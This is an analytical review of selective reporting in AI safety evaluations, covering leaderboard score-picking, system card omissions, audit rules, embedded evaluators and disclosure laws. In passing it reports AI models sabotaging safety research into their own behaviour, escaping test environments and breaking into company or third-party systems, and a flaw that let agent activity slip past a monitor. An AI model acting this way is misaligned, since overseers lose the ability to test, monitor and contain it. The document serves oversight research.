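The second part of the experiment used two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Each had done slightly better than the other on some internal tests. If such a gap reflects a real difference between the variants, new votes will not remove it. LMArena sees no harm in such gaps, because a good ranking should help developers find their best model. This defence works if the public gets the version that earned the score, but Singh and colleagues found nothing in the site's rules that guarantees this.

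Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. The researchers call private testing an undisclosed privilege of a few companies and found no private models from academic laboratories. LMArena says that it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer may submit as many versions as the site can handle, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. It did promise that if a developer has tested more than ten versions in parallel, the site will mark the published score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in.

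A system card has no equivalent of these new votes, so if a developer picks a lucky safety score from several runs, the score stays in the card until someone repeats the test, which few outsiders can do. The effect that LMArena describes as small and fading could therefore be larger and last longer in safety reports. The Arena count at least includes the number of versions tested, which a reader needs to correct for the selection.

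### Reviews of published safety reports

Reviewers who have only the published reports need something to compare them with. Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They looked only at benchmark tests of chemical and biological knowledge.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met, fully or in part, by at least one report. No report met the other seven. For example, none included a sample test question or a concrete description of which results would have led the developer to a different conclusion about risk. The reports did worse on individual tests than the total of 16 suggests. For any one test, Google DeepMind's met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria, and Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23.

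Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not with those of human experts. Readers could see that the model had improved, but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The virology comparison is not quite fair, because the experts took a harder version of the test. Still, a reader could have accepted every number in the original report and missed that the model performed at about the level of an expert.

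The expert scores missing from Google DeepMind's report were available elsewhere, and the report included margins of error for the virology test that the other two developers left out. The missing scores therefore do not show that Google DeepMind was hiding them. Each developer omitted something that a competitor published, and these omissions look more like the result of differing reporting practices than of a shared strategy.

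The assessments involve judgement. Two analysts usually scored each test separately, then settled disagreements with the third author and invited comments from the companies' safety teams. The sample favoured the industry because Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports available. Some other companies had published too little to assess.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compared whether developers tested their models before adding safeguards, afterwards, or both. For models that are now old, it found that OpenAI had reported both kinds of test for o1. Anthropic had reported only tests of versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused, and Google had reported only tests of Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for R1.

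Bowen and colleagues then tried to fill part of the gap themselves. They gave four models harmless questions that require the kind of knowledge useful for chemical weapons, and then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the harmless questions correctly. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while o1 and the two other models complied with fewer than 15%. So an outsider can learn something about safeguards from a public model. But Bowen and colleagues had no access to the versions without safeguards, so the harmless questions were only a substitute for measuring what those versions could do.

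Readers can also compare a developer's report with its earlier ones. Simula compared the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination, which happens when test material gets into a model's training data and inflates its scores. Anthropic still disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google did. This method counts most against developers that used to be open, because readers can only notice that a detail was dropped if an earlier card included it.

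Simula also criticised a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. A reader of the card may therefore not know whether a published score describes the model that the public gets. Singh and colleagues raised the same problem about the Arena.

### Grades and counts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more companies in less detail. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence from before June 3, 2026. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a C+ for risk assessment, which covers tests of dangerous capabilities and access for outside testers.

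The grades are a poor measure of selective reporting. The information-sharing category covers incident reports and published instructions to models, but also a company's position on AI regulation and whether it endorsed a public statement about superintelligence. The experts chose their own weights, and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The institute sent the companies a survey to fill gaps in the public evidence, but only five answered. A company that tests its models thoroughly, publishes nothing and ignores the survey could get the same low grade as one that runs no tests.

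Mistral was one of the four that did not answer. It objected in a statement to Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly, since businesses that use them can add their own safety controls. The Axios article, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, also notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several graders share its concerns. This may affect how severe the grades are, but it does not explain why some companies publish much more than others.

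The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a Reuters report on the findings. Only 31 models had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model, and only nine had one by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

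Of the 31 results, 22 appeared only after the launch, too late to inform a decision about whether to allow the launch or start using the model. The nine companies made 857 releases, an average of 95 each, so many of these models were probably small or minor variants of others. A percentage of releases may therefore make the gap look wider than it is for the most capable models. The count also covers only Chinese companies, so it cannot show whether they publish less than their competitors in other countries.

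Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 models that were most popular in January 2026 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models that anyone can download. The models came from many countries. Of the 500, 498 had a model card, and 376 of the cards had some content about safety. Much of this content consisted of general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", and didn't describe any test.

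Chae and colleagues found that the amount of safety documentation depended on who had made the model and hardly at all on how many people had downloaded it, and they conclude that demand from users does not drive disclosure. This is a problem for the theory that silence unravels, which assumes that readers notice a missing result and penalize the developer for it. However, they measured documentation by counting words related to safety and governance, so a long disclaimer could score higher than one informative test result.

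### Why a result may be missing

If a report contains no result for some danger, the developer may never have run the test, or may have withheld the result for security reasons. The omission is selective reporting only if the developer hid the result because it was bad.

Security is a real concern when testing a model's biological and chemical weapons capabilities, because a detailed description of how testers got the most out of the model could help an attacker. Reed and colleagues also mention commercial value and the risk that published questions will end up in training data. They gave a developer credit for details it said it had left out as sensitive if a third party had confirmed them.

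Readers also cannot always match a test result to a model. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests by CAICT, a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government. In July 2025, CAICT published evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated nine of them as medium risk. Its tests have identified some high risks, but it has anonymised most of the results. A model with no published result under its name may therefore have been tested by CAICT.

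An example with invented numbers shows how much these explanations affect what an auditor can infer. Suppose one model in ten would do badly on a test of whether it helps with biological weapons, and half of all developers run the test. Of those that run it, a fifth withhold the result for security reasons, whether it is good or bad. The other four-fifths publish good results and hide bad ones.

Under these assumptions, 64% of reports have no result, and 16% of the models in those reports would do badly on the test. The rate for all models is 10%, so a missing result is only weak evidence that a particular model would do badly. If every developer ran the test, only 28% of reports would have no result, and 36% of the models in those reports would do badly. If a trusted outsider also confirmed which results were missing for security reasons, all the other missing results would be bad.

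The antidepressant trials come close to this last case. The FDA's files showed that the trials had taken place, and the companies could hardly claim that publishing them would be dangerous. The Chinese count is nearer the other extreme. In it, 813 of 857 releases have no safety disclosure, so silence is normal and gives an auditor little reason to suspect one model more than another. An omission is more suspicious when the developer usually publishes results from that test, so comparing successive cards can be worthwhile even without a record of all tests.

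### When developers publish bad news

Developers sometimes publish damaging findings about their own models. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 included tests by a British government institute, which found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research by working against attempts to test its own behaviour. The card also reported that the model had become worse at resisting prompt injection and at handling conversations about self-harm. Simula found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 reported comparable declines.

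Chinese companies have done the same. The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to pursue aims their developers did not intend, although Alibaba still failed on risk assessment. In December 2026, the state-run *Global Times* reported an unusual admission by the start-up MiniMax (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). MiniMax said that its new M4 model had shown during testing and training that it could break out of its test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure, and that the company had strengthened its systems as a result.

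These cases are consistent with the theory of disclosure, under which developers do not hide every unfavourable result. In the earlier example where three-quarters of developers had run a test, those developers published every danger score below about 67 because silence would have looked worse. The average for all models was 50, so a quarter of the published scores were worse than average. If a developer publishes a score of 60, that is no evidence that a developer with a score of 90 would also publish, or that the first developer has no worse result on another test.

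The finding that Mythos 5 interfered with safety research also came from an outside tester, the British institute. Since the institute already knew the result, Anthropic could not count on keeping it secret, and omitting it might have looked worse than the finding itself. In the theory, a developer gains the least from hiding a result in this situation. Publishing it is therefore weaker evidence of voluntary openness than publishing an equally bad result from a private test would be, though this does not show that Anthropic would otherwise have hidden it.

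The M4 finding may not have been bad news for MiniMax. A model that can escape a secure environment is alarming to a regulator but impressive to a customer who wants help with cybersecurity. MiniMax announced the finding along with others that advertised the model's strength, such as its ability to repair serious flaws in widely used software. The standard disclosure model assumes that every developer wants its model to seem less dangerous. But a developer that gains more from seeming capable than it loses from seeming dangerous will prefer to publish high scores and hide low ones.

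Such publicity can hurt the developer, however. Anthropic's Mythos system had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days on national security grounds. Neither Simula nor the Future of Life Institute says that the published test results prompted the order, but a developer that saw this might reasonably decide to say less about what its next model can do.

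The work on false payoff reports concerns incentives, not test scores, but it gives a reason not to assume that an unflattering statement is honest. In the inspection game where inspections cost the auditor nothing, the developer's most useful lie was that any chance of inspection would make it careless.

A developer can also publish a bad result and limit the damage by making it easy to miss. Simula complained that Anthropic had reported the declines in Mythos 5's safety quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. When a document runs to several hundred pages, most of the people who rely on its summary can miss a finding published inside it. Formal models of disclosure usually leave this out, because they treat a result as either shown or hidden and assume that the reader takes in everything shown. The antidepressant articles that put a better outcome ahead of the planned one also relied on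 readers overlooking the less prominent result.

Drug companies published three of the 36 unfavourable trials of the older antidepressants in journals as failures. A reader of those three articles might have concluded that the industry was willing to publish bad results, but the other 33 trials were either unpublished or reported as successes. Similarly, a developer that publishes everything and one that withholds results worse than some cut-off will both release some bad results. Only the second withholds the worst ones, and an outsider cannot observe that without knowing which tests the developer ran.

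## Rules that limit what a developer can leave out

Even a sceptical auditor often cannot tell which tests the developer ran or how it ran them. Several kinds of rule could help, though all of them leave the developer some choices.

### Announcing a response to every report

In the poaching game described earlier, the ranger loses out because it learns the poacher's apparent type and then picks the best patrol for that type. Gan and colleagues instead have the leader announce and commit to a policy before the follower reports anything. The policy lists the leader's strategy for each possible report. The follower then picks the report that serves it best and acts as a follower of the reported type would.

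The next example also comes from their paper, which leaves one small payoff as a variable. Here that payoff is set to 0.01. The follower is equally likely to be type A or type B.

| | Follower picks column 1 | Follower picks column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader picks row 1 | leader 1, type A 0, type B 0.2 | leader 0, type A 0.2, type B 0 |
| Leader picks row 2 | leader 0, type A 0.8, type B 1 | leader 0.01, type A 1, type B 0.8 |

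Type A always prefers column 2 and type B always prefers column 1. A leader that believes every report plays row 2 against type A, for a payoff of 0.01, and row 1 against type B, for a payoff of 1. Type B gets 0.2 if it reports honestly, but if type B claims to be type A, the leader plays row 2 and type B gets 0.8, even though it has to play column 2 to keep up the pretence. Both types therefore report A, and the leader always gets 0.01.

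Suppose the leader instead announces that it will play row 1 whatever the follower reports. Type B then gains nothing by lying, so it plays column 1 and the leader gets 1. Against type A the leader gets 0 instead of 0.01, but its average payoff rises from 0.01 to 0.5.

A leader can sometimes do better by using the report than by ignoring it. In the poaching game, the ranger should use a different patrol for each report. If the poacher reports type B, the ranger patrols the two areas almost evenly but slightly favours the first, so that type B prefers to attack the second. With this patrol, the ranger loses about 0.005 when the poacher really is type B. But a type A poacher that imitated type B would also have to attack the second area, which is worse for it than telling the truth. The ranger averages about 0.25, compared with 0 if it believes every report or uses one patrol for all of them.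 Under the usual tie-breaking rule, an indifferent type B would attack the first area, which the ranger would otherwise prefer. Here the ranger gains by steering type B to the second area instead.

An auditor could use the same idea for missing test results. It could announce that it will treat any model without a biological weapons result as having failed that test. A developer would then gain nothing by hiding a failure. The rule would also penalise developers with an innocent reason for withholding a result, unless they could show it to the auditor privately. Developers could also still choose how to test their models.

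The best policy can be hard to compute. Gan and colleagues prove that when there are many types, probably no fast method can get reasonably close to it in every game. The problem becomes manageable if there are only a few types, or if the leader may randomise over its responses to a report and uses only policies under which every type does best by reporting honestly. Birmpas and colleagues let the follower report any payoff matrix, so a policy would need a response to each of infinitely many reports, and any follower could misreport to get any of those responses. They expect this version to be very challenging but do not prove this. An auditor could avoid much of the difficulty by accepting only a few standard kinds of report.

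### Registering tests and reporting every run

A developer that registers a test states in advance which test it will run, on which version of the model, how many times, and how it will score the answers. The auditor then knows that a result should exist. In the earlier example, where only three-quarters of developers had run a test, a register would stop those with the worst scores from passing as untested. Turner and colleagues could count the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA kept such a record.

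The developer could still try out tests before choosing which ones to register. Suppose five versions of a test would give a model average danger scores of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. A developer that tries all five in private can register the first version, run it as promised and publish a score of about 20. Registration keeps the developer from reporting only a lucky run, but it doesn't keep the developer from choosing a lenient test. Drug companies can't do this as easily, because a trial needs patients and takes months, while a developer can often run a benchmark within hours and leave no trace outside the company. An auditor could choose the tests itself, or ask for the computer logs of what the developer ran.

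A rule that developers must report every run deals with luck more directly. Take the earlier test that safe models pass 90% of the time and unsafe models 20% of the time, with both kinds equally likely beforehand. A developer fails twice, passes on the third run and publishes only the pass. An auditor that thinks there was one run will conclude that the model is 82% likely to be safe. If the developer reports all three runs, the probability falls to about 7%:

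(0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.07

The developer still chose when to stop, but this doesn't mislead an auditor that sees the whole sequence and knows the pass rates.

The weak point is the definition of a run. If the developer can discard the two failures on the grounds that the setup was faulty, the auditor is back at 82%. Developers have to discard some runs, so a workable rule would require them to list those runs and give the reasons. Developers would also still decide how hard to test the model's capabilities. If they made only half-hearted attempts, the auditor would learn little about what a determined attacker could achieve, even from a complete record.

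### Reporting how an evaluation was done

Audit cards, which Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025, give readers the context of an evaluation. A card covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Throughout, the card should justify choices and state assumptions and limitations.

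Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on each subject, from 0 for no information to 2 for a full account. The highest average was 1.25, for what was evaluated. The reports averaged 0.35 on access and resources, and 0.15 on the selection and payment of auditors, where 17 of the 20 gave no information. Selection and payment may matter a great deal, because in the Gujarat experiment, a reform that stopped polluters from choosing and paying their own auditors, and added random checks, removed most of the false readings.

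*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that developers ran 68% of them internally. The same few outside evaluators appear repeatedly, and some receive money from the developers whose models they help evaluate.

An audit card leaves the developer free to choose the tests and to withhold results. The scores also measure how thorough a report is rather than how good the testing was, so a developer that explained why nobody had reviewed its work would get full marks for that item. The card does make some omissions visible. A reader who learns that the evaluators had two days and no access to a version without safeguards will put less weight on a reassuring result.

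### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outside evaluators work within the developer's organization, usually at its offices. They would have about the same access to systems, staff and documents as the company's own risk assessors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had already called for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at leading companies.

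With this access, evaluators could compare a system card with the internal test records and ask the staff who ran the tests about any gaps. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues expect embedded evaluators to be better at spotting omissions. But their paper is mainly about the risks of developers' own use of AI, so checking system cards for missing results would be an extra task for the evaluators.

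In one of the two trials so far, one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system that monitors AI agents at Anthropic. The employee found that changing a single setting could make the system misclassify an agent's activity, so monitoring would probably miss it. METR thought the flaw would have been very hard to find without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

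The second trial followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, and asked for a fuller set of transcripts when the first set was limited. But they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to rely for much of the analysis on AI agents that were often unreliable.

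OpenAI could also redact any nonpublic information from what the public saw, except for an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. A broader METR report that drew on the Anthropic trial left out some supporting context without marking each omission. Charnock and colleagues recommend much narrower redaction rights. The developer could remove sensitive information but not a finding that was merely unfavourable, and the evaluators would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

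Selective reporting can also happen earlier, because a developer that can choose when to invite evaluators may invite them when it expects a good result. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to be present continuously and to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's has also promised ongoing access.

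Some agreements might also include an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings but still requires an announcement that the review took place. Disclosure theory suggests that this announcement matters a lot, because readers who know about the review can treat a missing report as a bad sign. If the developer could hide the review too, readers would have no reason to be suspicious.

### What happens to the findings

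An evaluation can be independent and complete without changing anything. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. Of the 1,120 findings in these reports, the researchers classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard.

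Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the company. A response counted only if the company described a particular measure, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly linked it to the finding. A company that fixed a problem without saying so publicly would therefore count as not having responded. The study shows that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company acted, but not that companies ignored 86% of the findings.

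The researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some effect on policy, but governments took binding action in only one case. If adverse findings rarely have consequences, more accurate reporting gives the developer little extra reason to be careful.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that much of the talk about verifying developers' claims is premature. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, about the risk that humans lose control of AI. Cotra says that on this subject companies' claims are too general to confirm or disprove, and no company's claims cover all the important questions. Cotra therefore argues that outside investigators should begin by producing far more evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

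Cotra expects three benefits from this. Companies could learn safety methods from competitors in enough detail to copy them. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from fast development, could take part in setting standards. And readers could judge the evaluators themselves, which would make it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one.

The third benefit is the most relevant to selective reporting, because readers have to trust an evaluator that publishes only its verdict just as they would a developer that publishes only its best scores. Cotra concedes that evaluators cannot publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but did not include the prompts or code. There is also a case for doing some verification now, because an evaluator can check whether a developer ran the tests it listed or left any out, even while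 scientists still disagree about what the results mean.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators rely on what employees tell them, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how difficult this can become. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company said on October 9 it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A week earlier, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information With Outside Group* (Tech Times UK, 2026) had mentioned reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

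The researchers dispute the company's account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job and he received no further details. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also fear that the company's communications about the dismissals have discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

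OpenAI has not said publicly which information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot determine which account is right. Whichever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. Charnock and colleagues list self-censorship by staff as a weakness of embedded assessments. It would be hard to detect, because an evaluator cannot mark a conversation that never took place in its report the way it can mark a redaction. An agreement specifying what staff may share would protect them and help a developer with a genuine complaint about a leak.

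### Legal duties in December 2026

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of those risks, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

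The developer chooses the tests under this law, and neither the public nor the state automatically sees the full results. The developer may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must describe the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A selective summary might count as misleading, but the law does not require developers to publish every result.

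The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. By the deterrence test described earlier, if the chance of having to pay were 10%, that penalty would deter only a developer that stood to gain less than $100,000 from the violation. An early release of a leading model is probably worth far more than that.

The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risks. The public may get only a summary. These developers must also have qualified, independent outside evaluators test each of these models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a suitable evaluator. The developer selects the evaluators and most of the tests, although the European Commission can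 evaluate a model itself.

A false report could cost a developer much more in Europe than in California. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for answering a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. An answer that gives only the good results could count as incomplete, but officials have to know enough to ask for the others.

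Illinois's SB 315 (2026) adds a yearly outside audit. Large developers must themselves hire a third party to check whether they comply with the law's rules on risk frameworks.

### Security, secrecy and less testing

Openness creates security risks. A detailed account of how testers drew dangerous knowledge out of a model could help an attacker do the same, and a description of a company's monitoring could help someone evade it. If evaluators have remote access, thieves could steal their credentials. Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work can be safer, since evaluators can use company computers and leave sensitive material in the building.

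On-site evaluators are also likely to learn trade secrets, sometimes by overhearing a conversation. One remedy is a waiting period before they can join a competitor. The United States already imposes a one-year ban on some senior bank examiners taking paid work from the banks they supervised. Legal exposure is harder to remove. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report, and an AI developer could likewise have to produce an evaluator's findings in a lawsuit. As long as assessments are voluntary, only developers that agree to take part face these risks.

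A duty to publish every result can also discourage testing. Suppose everyone thinks a model is 80% likely to be safe, and the auditor approves any model it considers at least 75% likely to be safe. If the developer runs no test, the model will certainly be approved. If it runs a perfect test and has to publish the result, it faces a 20% chance of refusal. A developer that cares only about approval will therefore not run the test, and if the model is unsafe, nobody will find out before its release.

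The duty to publish even makes the auditor trust a developer that reports nothing more than it otherwise would. If the penalties for hiding a result are severe, the auditor can assume that such a developer has no result to hide, so it keeps its estimate of 80% and approves the model.

An auditor can avoid this by also requiring the test. If it commits to refusing every untested model, the developer will run the test and get approval 80% of the time. The auditor will then always make the right decision, instead of doing so 80% of the time. It must keep its word, because a developer that expected it to relent would still skip the test. The rule also covers only dangers the auditor has thought to name. To find unfamiliar ones, developers have to explore without knowing what they will find, and having to publish every early result could make them more reluctant to look.
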